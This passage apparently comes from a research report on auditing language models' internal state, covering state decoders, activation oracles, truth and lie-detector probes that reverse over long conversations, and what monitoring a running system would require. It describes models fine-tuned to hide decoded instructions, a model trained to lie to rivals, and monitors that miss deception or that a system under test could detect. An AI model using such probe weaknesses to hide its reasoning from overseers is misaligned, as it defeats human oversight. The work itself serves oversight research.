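Another approach is to decode the entire state at once and see how much of the original text can be recovered. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*. They studied Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2 and a recurrent language model with a fixed-size state. They ran a text through a Mamba model with frozen weights and saved its final state. They then started a second copy of the model from that state and trained this copy, the *decoder*, to write out the text from the state alone.

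The researchers scored the rebuilt texts with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the original. With the smallest model (130 million parameters), the score was 98.6 out of 100 for 4-token texts, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256 tokens. Larger models generally did better on the longer texts. Tokens near the beginning were missing up to six times as often as those near the end.

The decoder's accuracy varied with the kind of content, which matters to an auditor. In news text, the decoder for the smallest model left out 50.8 per cent of numbers and 35.8 per cent of tokens in the names of organisations. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, these figures fell to 22.7 and 12.3 per cent, but numbers and organisations were still the worst categories of their kind. The decoder recovered texts in African American Vernacular English less accurately than matching texts in Standard American English.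 When one token was repeated many times, the decoder usually got the token right but the number of repetitions wrong.

The decoder often wrote a different number instead of leaving a gap. In one of the paper's examples, 42 became 57. Most digits in the wrong numbers didn't match the originals. A reader without the original would see fluent text with a believable number and no sign that the number was wrong.

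Hossain and colleagues link the lost information to Mamba's training data. Numbers take many forms, each rare in that data, and the state retained less of texts to which the model assigned low probability. But they acknowledge that the decoder may cause some of the errors by failing to extract information that is present in the state. They are somewhat reassured by having reproduced earlier findings about how Mamba forgets.

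The decoder's output can also contain more than the state holds, because the decoder is a language model and can fill in predictable words that the state never stored. Random number sequences, which can't be guessed, scored 0.5 at 256 tokens, compared with 66.5 for ordinary text. Part of that gap may come from the state storing numbers less well, and part from the decoder guessing ordinary words. An auditor could separate the two by running the decoder from a blank state and counting how many words it still gets right.

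### Recovering a table of facts

A decoder has to learn its translation from examples, but in a simple enough network, the slow weights already provide one. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer Mamba, with its gates and other nonlinear parts removed, on a recall task. The network reads a list of pairs, such as A 6 B 3 C 7, and must answer 7 when it later sees C. Without the nonlinear parts, each token adds an outer product to the state, as in plain linear attention.

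If each possible token had its own row and column in the state, the state would be easy to read. The entry for key A and value 6 would be 1, and the entries for pairs that never occurred would be 0. But a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens would need over a million entries. The trained network instead gives each token a short vector, chosen so that different tokens' vectors are nearly orthogonal. It stores outer products of these vectors, and the resulting numbers look random. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, a standard way of storing many possible labels in little space.

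To read the stored content, the researchers multiplied the state on one side by the matrix that turns tokens into queries, and on the other by the matrix that turns the layer's output into scores for each token. Both matrices come from the slow weights. The result has one column for every possible key and one row for every possible value.

For a small example, suppose that there are three keys (A, B and C) and three values (6, 3 and 7), and that the network has only two dimensions for each. It can't make three vectors orthogonal in two dimensions, so it spaces them evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). After reading A 6 and B 3, its state is [1.25, −0.43; −0.43, 0.75], which means nothing to a reader. Multiplying by the key and value vectors gives:

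| | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 6 | 1.25 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Value 3 | −1.00 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Value 7 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

The two stored pairs stand out, but there is also a fainter entry for C and 7, a pair the network never read. This entry appears because only four numbers represent the table's nine entries. Given C, the network would output 7, so the table correctly predicts the network's behavior but does not accurately show what it has read.

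In the researchers' trained network, the recovered table closely matched the real one. The vocabulary contains every key, so an inspector can try them all, and the recovered table covers the entire memory rather than a single write.

The same analysis gives a limit on how much an inspector could be missing. If a state has N × D numbers, V is the vocabulary size and F is the number of stored pairs, the chance of recalling a pair correctly is approximately

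p = Φ(√(N·D / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the given value. With N = 16, D = 64 and V = 1,024, the formula gives about 97 per cent for 16 pairs and 44 per cent for 64. An auditor could conclude that such a state can't reliably hold hundreds of arbitrary pairs, without decoding anything.

Both results depend heavily on the simplifications. Full Mamba models did follow the same curve once the researchers adjusted one of the curve's constants to fit, and released Mamba-2 models also recalled less as the number of facts grew. But Koren and colleagues demonstrated the projection on the simplified network, where keys are single tokens. In the upper layers of a large model, a key may stand for something like "the person mentioned two sentences ago", and nobody has a list of all such keys.

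### Describing activations in words

Other researchers have trained language models to read a model's activations and describe them in ordinary language. An inspector could then ask what a model has learned, without having to choose keys or label components. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces this approach to LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model on activations paired with questions and answers.

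#### Learning to answer questions

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a much wider range of questions. Their *oracle* is a fine-tuned copy of the model under inspection. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, and the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. They trained it on about a million examples of three tasks:

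- answering questions about the instructions that a model had received, such as what tone it should take
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- predicting the words just before or after the activations

The researchers tested the oracles on models with known secrets, including some fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. Its frequent wrong guesses sound as certain as its correct ones because it was not trained to express doubt.

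#### Learning to describe and rebuild

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, without questions and answers. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as −2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine between the two activations. The reward is 0 for a perfect match, −0.2 for a cosine of 0.9, and −2 for an unrelated vector.

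This reward does not require the description to be true or even readable. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the descriptions stay in fluent English because both models first train on summaries of the preceding text and a penalty discourages them from drifting away from that starting point. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that the reconstruction can depend on a description's wording even when what it says is false, so the two models can in effect develop a private code that looks like English.

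Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, scored the descriptions of activations on tasks with known answers. Every score improved during the first 100 training steps, but some then declined even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. One way to earn the reward is to repeat the text that produced the activation. This tells an auditor nothing new if they already have the text, but it would be very useful to someone who had kept a model's memory and lost the text it came from.

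In one test, Qwen3-8B was used to predict when a book was written, or a writer's age or native language. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with either input. An operator who still has the context may therefore learn more by giving it to a stronger model than by decoding a weaker model's activations.

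#### Have they been tested on content learned in context?

Only a few tests come close to checking whether content learned from the context can be read. Karvonen and colleagues included models that receive a hidden instruction in an encoded part of the prompt, then decode and follow it without mentioning it. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The instruction came from the context, but the models had learned to decode and hide such instructions through fine-tuning.

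Fraser-Taliente's group gave a model about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked either the right option every time or a wrong one every time. They then checked whether the descriptions correctly reported what the square meant. This test is much closer to lifetime learning, because the square's meaning comes only from the examples. However, as Bazzani and Mossing point out, that meaning is also a fact about the text, so a correct description doesn't prove that the model uses it.

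Their own version tests whether the model uses the information. Qwen3-8B is given 30 questions with the right option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. If it gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the misleading mark and ask again, to see whether the mark caused the mistake. Another model is used to identify the cause from a description of the activation at the last mark. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a description could include what a model has detected in its context and still not show how its behaviour has changed.

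A sharper test could use the swapped labels from Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, in which "positive" came to mean something else. A good description of the model's activations would have to give the new meaning, and researchers could compare that description with what another model infers from the prompt alone.

Describing every token of a long transcript takes a lot of compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over stretches of text. This made it easier to detect signs that a model knew it was making something up, because they ran through the whole invented passage, but a secret word that showed up at only one position got lost in the average. Another problem is that a concept missing from a description may still be present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that may fail to mention particular concepts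 even when the activations represent them.

These decoders read the activations that pass between layers, not a fast weight matrix or a key-value cache, so they can find stored content only if the model has retrieved it for the token being read. If the matrix is [3, 0; 1, 2] and the current query is (1, 0), the layer returns (3, 1), and that output doesn't reveal that (0, 2) is stored under another key. To find it, an inspector would have to give the model a text that makes it query that key, and so would already need some idea of what the model might have learned.

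## Does a reading taken early still hold later?

Researchers usually train a probe, sparse autoencoder or activation oracle once, then apply it to activations the model computes later. Those activations depend on the model's state, which changes with every token. A tool that worked well on fresh conversations could therefore give an auditor wrong answers an hour into a long one.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this on the open model Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a truth probe on short prompts, then filled the context with conversation and applied the same probe again.

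### The probe and its score

They built the probe in three steps:

1. They wrote yes-or-no questions on general matters, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. "Yes" was correct for half of them.
2. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its own answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations as it processed that word.
3. On 90 per cent of the questions, they fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give a score, φ. A high φ means that the answer looks correct. They kept the other questions for testing.

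Because the researchers fill in both answers, they can also see how the model represents an answer it would never give. They summarise the results with a *margin*, which adds up the gap between the two answers over all the questions:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

The margin is positive when correct answers score higher and negative when the order has reversed. Here is what it would do for one question, with invented scores:

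| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Both scores fall by 3 | −1 | −5 | 4 |
| The order reverses | −1 | 1 | −2 |

A monitor on a live conversation can't compute a margin, because it has only the model's answer and no answer key. It has to compare φ with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of zero, it would wrongly flag the correct answer in the second row, even though the margin hasn't changed. Lampinen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in one conversation, where every answer's score drifted towards "false".

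### Opposite day

The first test used a prompt of three exchanges. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model then gives two absurd replies, one of which puts all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe separated correct from wrong answers much less well after the announcement, and after the two replies it scored wrong answers higher than correct ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way, and both effects also appeared, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B.

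The most likely explanation is that the probe hadn't isolated truth. In an ordinary chat, the correct answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe fitted on ordinary chats could be tracking either. The researchers therefore refitted the probe on training data that included opposite-day versions of the general questions, so that its direction had to mark the correct answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it. They used this more robust probe for their main experiments.

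### Two replayed conversations

One conversation was a published exchange in which a user and a model discuss the model's consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had taken part in neither, but the researchers put the text into its context as if it had and measured the probe's margin as the conversation went on.

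The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions on the conversation's own topic turned negative. The model's answers changed too. This table shows the percentage it got right.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness talk | After chakra talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
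| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

An auditor who checked the probe on general facts at the end of the chakra conversation would have found it in good order, although it was now wrong about the one subject that had come up. The identity questions are a partial exception to the pattern. They were meant to be independent of context, but accuracy on them dropped by more than a quarter after the conversation in which the model claimed to be a god. (Whether a model is right to deny having experiences is open to dispute, which is a good reason to give the chakra result more weight.)

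Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

- **Live conversation.** When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages almost the same, the margin reversed in much the same way.
- **Argument.** In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side.
- **Fiction.** After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name moved it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.
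- **Correction.** The researchers added one exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that this was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions recovered substantially but didn't become positive again. The margin on general facts unexpectedly shrank.
- **Size.** The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker version of the effect, and the 4-billion one showed little reliable change. The small model may simply make less use of its context.

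#### Role-play again

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations reorganise to fit whatever role it is playing. The argument script is their best evidence, since a lasting change in what the model represents as true would be unlikely to reverse with each speaker. This matches the earlier evidence that personas brought on by context are mostly performance.

This is a problem, though, for any monitor that looks for a mismatch between what a model says and what it represents as true. In the chakra conversation, the researchers interpreted the model as playing a role, yet the mismatch had disappeared.

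Sturgeon and colleagues found the opposite with historical personas, whose false beliefs kept scoring close to other falsehoods. One possible explanation is that the personas came from facts about a person's life, while the tested claims concerned matters like the aether. Those claims may have behaved like the general facts in the chakra conversation, which weren't discussed either and whose scores also held steady. To check this, someone could have the persona argue for the aether over ten turns and then apply the probe. The two groups also read the probe in different places, Sturgeon's on statements in the user's turn and Lampinen's on the model's own answers. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon's group got similar results when they scored statements in the model's turn.

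The DeepMind team lists several limits. They tested few concepts and few conversations, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. Asking a test question may change the role the model is playing. They read the probe after the answer was in place, so they couldn't test whether the direction influences what the model says. They also haven't established how the change happens.

### Steering that pushes the other way

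If a direction's meaning can change during a conversation, adding it to the activations may also have a different effect later on. To test this, Lampinen's group fitted a new direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicts whether the model will say "Yes". In an empty context, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to everything. At the end of the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No" to the chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, steering pushed answers the same way before and after.

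An operator who had tested the intervention in an empty context and in the long consciousness conversation would have had good reason to trust it, but it would still have backfired in the chakra conversation. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula for persona switches, steering adds a·m to the log-odds, with the same a however much context there is, so the formula can't describe a case like this one, in which a changes sign.

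### Has the truth gone, or only the reading?

A reversed probe could mean that the model has stopped representing the truth, or that the truth now lies along a direction the probe doesn't read. Suppose the activations for correct and wrong answers differ by a vector of length m, at an angle θ to the probe's direction. The probe then measures a gap of

m cos θ

If the direction separating true from false answers turns by 60 degrees, a fixed probe picks up half the difference between them. At 90 degrees it picks up none, and at 120 degrees it picks up half with the sign reversed, even though the two kinds of answer are as far apart as before. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures how much the difference turns and changes in length when four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters receive context for a statement. A change in length alone would preserve the ranking of answers but could still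 make a fixed threshold misclassify some of them.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed that the truth can remain readable after a probe's readings reverse. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer therefore always match with allies and always differ with rivals, so fitting a probe only on conversations with allies can't separate the two.

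Jayabahu scored the probes with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores above a randomly chosen example of the other. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means every pair is ranked the wrong way round. On a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward until it always lied to rivals, the probe fitted on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which wouldn't be available for a model that has never been caught lying. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt. In a version where the model had to work out the bit, a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation could still read it in the deeper layers,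 but the model lied less reliably.

Lampinen's group kept their probe fixed, so a new one fitted at the end of the chakra conversation might still have found the correct answers. But refitting can also fail. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded system prompts. Probes refitted for each prompt on honest answers scored from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, while one fixed probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on honest answers, but on lies the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. On another task the fixed probe failed, scoring 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000.

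A probe's direction depends on the wording of its prompts even without a conversation. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) used 36 combinations of wording in ten small models to build directions meant to detect whether a model thinks it is being tested. Two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they were built from the same wording and different examples, but only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, when the wordings differed. Awareness of testing seemed to rise with model size under some wordings and fall under others.

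### Probes trained on harder contexts

If a probe fails because two things always occurred together in its training data, the obvious remedy is to add examples where one occurs without the other. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tries this on models playing personas who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The paper counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the persona would believe the statement.

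Their data set has 8,916 short answers from three models, and they scored each probe in two ways. The first left every answer under the prompt that produced it, which makes the task too easy because a probe can succeed by detecting the persona's prompt. The second placed the true and false answers under the same persona prompt. They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience, using questions where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B and five of the ten probes.

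| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

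The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score for obedience is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its result on the personas is more impressive, because the training data contained no personas. It scored at least 0.900 on all three models, including Gemma 3 27B. The researchers still expect other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on every confound test but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

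This remedy may not solve the problem, because it is very close to what Lampinen's group did with opposite day, and their more robust probe still reversed. The two tests differ in at least two ways that could matter. Von Klinski's group used single questions under a one-line persona prompt and read the probe at the end of a full sentence. Lampinen's group used conversations in which the model had apparently been making the disputed claims for several turns, and read the probe on one word. Von Klinski and colleagues leave long conversations to future work. Their probe and the chakra script both work with Gemma 3 27B, so it would be easy to run the probe on that script and see whether it reverses too.

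Drift isn't always this severe. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models over ten-turn conversations. After the first turn, the probes still separated models told to be at one extreme from models told to be at the other in all 32 combinations of model and concept, with statistical significance in 31. The average gap narrowed from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations for interest and from 2.5 to 1.9 for impulsivity. The probes became less sensitive but did not reverse, though the conversations weren't arguing the model into a position on the concept being measured.

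#### Long inputs are a different problem

Google has also built probes for very long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most, had a test error of about 2.38 per cent after training on long contexts. Training on these contexts, some of which ran to a million tokens, cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system, had a test error of 2.53 per cent after training only on short contexts.

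Another of the paper's designs takes the highest of a series of rolling averages. Suppose 100 consecutive tokens in a text of 100,000 each score 5 and the rest score 0. The average over the whole text is 0.005, which a monitor would miss, but the highest average over any 100 consecutive tokens is 5. This helps a probe find a short passage in a long text, but if the passage scores −5 because the conversation has reversed the direction's meaning, the highest rolling average will miss it too. The low error rates are good evidence that length alone needn't make a probe fail, but they don't show how well it would work on a model whose own output has led it to a new position.

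### Do sparse autoencoders assume that time doesn't matter?

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that sparse autoencoders have a related problem built into their training. In symbols, an autoencoder rebuilds the activation x_t as D z_t, where D is its dictionary and z_t holds the coefficients at token t. Training minimises a sum over tokens:

Σ_t [ ‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λ R(z_t) ]

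The penalty R keeps most entries of z_t at zero. Minimising this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable z's, given the activations, under the prior

P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ R(z_1)) × … × exp(−λ R(z_T))

A prior that is a product of one factor per token treats the tokens as independent. Under this prior, a component is no more likely to be active at token 51 if it was active at token 50. It also assumes that token 500 needs about as many components as token 5.

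Lubana and colleagues found that real activations in two language models fit neither assumption. Their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe them, rose steadily with position in the text. The correlation between activations a given distance apart also depended on position. Both measures stayed nearly flat in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position. In the real activations, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current activation.

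The prior only biases training, so an autoencoder can still learn components that stay active over many tokens if they reconstruct the activations better. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a component persists in the model after the component becomes active, even for autoencoders trained without information about time. Adding component activity from earlier tokens also improved the reconstruction of later ones, while adding activity from unrelated documents didn't. So ordinary autoencoders capture some of the structure over time but leave some of it unused.

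#### Splitting each activation in two

Lubana's group proposes *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which treats an activation as the sum of a predictable part and a novel part. A small attention layer estimates the predictable part from earlier activations, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder handles the rest. On web text in Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 79 per cent of the variance, the same as the best ordinary autoencoder. Its predictable part followed the slow-changing half of the activations much more closely than ordinary autoencoders did (a similarity of 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.37).

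The experiment closest to lifetime learning used a map that the model could only have learned from its context. The researchers labelled the points of a small network with everyday words such as "apple" and "car" and gave the model a 500-token random walk through it. The predictable part clearly reproduced the map's layout, while ordinary autoencoders recovered it only partially. Replacing the current point's code with another point's shifted the model's next-word predictions to the other point's neighbours for four of the nine points. No ordinary autoencoder allowed this kind of edit.

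The method is an early version, as its inventors stress. It assumes that the novel parts are independent of each other, and it worked poorly in a deep layer of a Llama model, where the novel part dominated. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a simpler approach, adding a training term that pushes one group of components to have similar values at neighbouring tokens and different values in different texts.

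However, Temporal Feature Analysis drops only the assumption that tokens are independent, and only for the predictable part. It still assumes that each component's meaning stays constant, because it uses the same dictionary D at every position. If a component labelled "true statement" came to mark chakra claims halfway through a conversation, the method might give a smoother account of when the component was active, but the label would still be wrong.

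## What would monitoring a changing state require?

To find out what a running system has learned, an operator has to capture its state, trace the contents to their sources, interpret them, compare the state with a baseline, test the system again, and decide in advance which results call for action. The resources needed for capture are the easiest to estimate, because capture is mostly a matter of storage and arithmetic.

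### Three ways to capture a state

A matrix layer in Qwen3.5-0.8B has 16 heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix, so its state is 262,144 numbers. For each token, a head adds the outer product of a key and a value with 128 entries each. Recording that write takes 258 numbers per head, including two for the gates, or 4,128 for all 16 heads. Recording 64 writes therefore takes about as much space as saving the whole state once.

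The operator can save snapshots, record every write, or record only the text. The table gives the storage each option requires for one layer and a text of 100,000 tokens, assuming 16-bit numbers and four bytes per token of text.

| What the operator saves | Storage | What an auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| The state after every token | 52 GB | Every state |
| Every write | 0.8 GB | Every state, after some arithmetic, and each token's contribution |
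| The state every 32,000 tokens and at the end | 2 MB | Four states |
| The text | 0.4 MB | Every state, if the auditor can recompute it |

The first three figures grow with the number of matrix layers, but the operator needs only one copy of the text. In a model with 18 such layers, the record of writes would take about 15 GB.

Snapshots more than 64 tokens apart take up less space than a record of writes, but they can't show what each token added. A key-value cache doesn't have this problem, because one copy at the end contains all the earlier ones.

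The copy also has to be complete. *M²AdaptVLA* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The policy's visual memory has 1,052,672 fast weights, but the policy also carries stored features from its last five decisions, recent force readings, a set of adapter weights that it adjusts whenever its predicted forces turn out wrong, and the running totals of the optimiser that adjusts them. An auditor who copied only the fast weights couldn't resume the run.

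### Recomputing the state from the text

Recording only the text uses by far the fewest resources, but it works only if the auditor can reproduce the state by running the text through the model again. That requires the exact slow weights, the software that ran them, and the complete input in its original order, including system prompts, loaded notes, images and the results of tool calls.

The record also needs to include the model's own replies. If the auditor had the model generate them again, a rounding difference could change one word, and the conversation would diverge from there. Feeding the recorded replies back in limits the differences to small numerical errors.

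Those errors come from rounding. In the half-precision format, which uses 16 bits per number, 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048 because the format can't represent 2049. Adding another 1 gives 2048 again, but adding the two 1s first gives a total of 2050. A graphics chip can add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling, so two runs on the same text can end in slightly different states. In a matrix layer, later writes build on the error.

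Tan and colleagues describe a replay check for a single write. They train their robot policy on sequences cut into segments of 12 decisions, and at the start of each segment they recompute the last write of the previous one. To do this, they save the state from before that write and the original camera images, then run the images through the same network. With the slow weights held fixed, the stored entries should have exactly the same timestamps and order as the originals, and the feature values and fast weight changes should agree up to numerical precision. They recompute the write so that training signals can reach it, not to audit it, and they give no measurement of how closely the two states agreed. An auditor replaying a conversation would have to repeat the operation thousands of times in a row.

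The same paper also has an example of how a replay can go wrong. Its write measures the spread of 256 numbers in two places, dividing by 255 in one and by 256 in the other. Someone who rebuilt the write from a standard software routine, using one formula for both, would get one measurement wrong by about 0.2 per cent every time.

A replay's usefulness to a monitor also depends on what it reproduces. *EmbodiedIntentBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots on missions, rebuilds the timing, resource use and outcome of each run from recorded inputs, and notes that this establishes consistency without reproducing the neural network's calculations. Replaying conversations this way could confirm that a monitor's own log was consistent, but it would give no information about the state.

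The most sensible approach is probably to record the text and save occasional snapshots of the state. To recover the state at token 90,000, an auditor could start from a snapshot at token 64,000 and process the next 26,000 tokens. The auditor could then check the replay by continuing to the next snapshot, at token 96,000, and comparing the two states. Rounding rules out an exact match, so the comparison needs a tolerance.

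### Is a log of the inputs enough?

Someone could object that most of the remaining work is unnecessary, because an operator who has the slow weights and the inputs already has everything that determines the state, and people can read the inputs. Some evidence supports this view. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, a strong model given only the text was far more accurate than a weaker model given descriptions of its own activations.

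An input log shows what the system read, but what the system learned from that also depends on the slow weights. The slot machine agents trained on unrelated machines and those trained on linked pairs drew different conclusions about machine B from the same pulls, and nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by reading their logs.

In Berczi and colleagues' experiment, the log would contain up to 32 accurate and harmless facts about a man's life. A careful reviewer might see the pattern but would have to guess how a particular model would respond to it. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 responded quite differently on unrelated questions. Replaying the log would reproduce the model's state, but the reviewer would still have to interpret that state.

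If an operator can keep only one thing, I would keep the input log, because replay and tracing both depend on it. It doesn't replace the later steps.

### Tracing content to its source

Tan and colleagues' robot shows why an auditor would want to trace what is in a state. In one task it has to close an open drawer, pick up an object, and reopen the same drawer. In one run the paper traces, the inside of the drawer was last clearly visible at step 240, and the features stored at that step dropped out of the bank at step 320. By step 864 the robot had reopened the right drawer, and the bank then held only entries from steps 784 to 848.

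An auditor who searched the bank for the reason behind the robot's choice would have found no entries from when the drawer was first open. The information may have come through the fast weights, since each new entry includes a reading from them. The robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with this memory and in 14 of 20 with a bank that stored each frame independently, but this is modest evidence because the difference could be chance.

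With a record of writes, an auditor could trace an answer to the tokens that contributed to it, using the sum over tokens that Yang and colleagues derived for DeltaNet. Without one, the auditor would have to replay the text, or delete parts of it and see whether the answer changes.

Tracing also requires knowing where each input came from. A sentence may come from the user, a web page, another agent or a note that the agent wrote last week. The state has no separate field for the source, so the operator has to label the text as it arrives. Each snapshot also needs a label that gives the version of the slow weights, the starting state and the text that led to it. A checksum is enough to show that nobody has altered the saved file.

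### Interpreting a state and choosing a baseline

Interpretation is the weakest of the six steps. WriteSAE can partly stand in for one write at a time, and probes can give reversed readings late in a conversation. An operator with a copy of the state can test for this by giving the copy right and wrong answers to questions with known answers and checking whether the probe still ranks them correctly at that point in the conversation. Some of the questions would have to be about the conversation's own subject, because that is where Lampinen and colleagues' probe failed.

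The distance a state's numbers have moved from a baseline is a poor guide to how the model's behaviour has changed. Suppose a layer's matrix is [3, 0; 1, 2] and every later query will point along (1, 0). For the query (1, 0), the layer returns (3, 1). The table shows two possible changes to the matrix.

| New matrix | Distance moved | Returned for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 10; 1, 12] | 14.1 | (3, 1) |
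| [1, 0; 3, 2] | 2.8 | (1, 3) |

The smaller change to the matrix reversed the answer, while one five times as large had no effect. An operator would therefore do better to compare how the system behaves when started from each state than to measure how far apart the states are. The blank state is one natural baseline. Another is the state after an equally long text on an unrelated topic, a control that Geng and colleagues' experiments lacked.

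*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) sets out a careful version of this comparison for robots:

1. Take two memories that could each have led to the same present moment, and make everything else identical, including the images, the instruction, the controller's state and the clocks. If a check finds any difference, drop the pair and don't replace it.
2. Run the frozen policy once with each memory, using the same random numbers.
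3. Score both actions in both of the situations that the memories came from, which gives four scores.

The slot machine agents show why four scores are useful. Swapping the state (3, 1, 1, 3) for (1, 3, 3, 1) changes the agent's choice from A to B, so the memory affects the action. To show that the memory guides the action, the tester must also find that A pays better in the environment where the first state formed, and B in the environment where the second formed. A faulty memory that made the agent switch machines arbitrarily would also change its actions, but the scores would not show this pattern.

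### Testing a copy of the live system

An operator can learn something about a state without interpreting it at all, by testing the system from a snapshot:

1. Copy the complete state of the live system.
2. Start a separate run from that copy for each question in a fixed set.
3. Compare the answers with those the system gives from the baseline.
4. Delete the test runs.

Questioning a copy of the state leaves the live system unaffected. Without the copy, each question would enter the state and could affect everything afterwards. The software has to support copying, however. Young found that Qwen3.5's matrix layers change their state in place, and so made a full copy of the cache for every condition of the replacement test.

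Cost is one limit. Suppose an operator asks 200 questions about a 500,000-token conversation on Kimi K3. At Kimi's price for reloaded input, $0.30 per million tokens, each question costs $0.15 before the model writes anything, so the whole set costs at least $30. (Kimi's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.) Asking all 200 questions is affordable before an agent takes an irreversible action, but expensive every few minutes.

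The tests also cover only the questions someone thought to include, and only the moment when the tests were run. Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a persona that rarely appeared in one test could give most of the answers a few dozen examples later. The system might also detect that it is being tested. A question about poisons would stand out during a long session on accounting software. But questions that blended in would have to vary between conversations, which would make the results harder to compare with a baseline.

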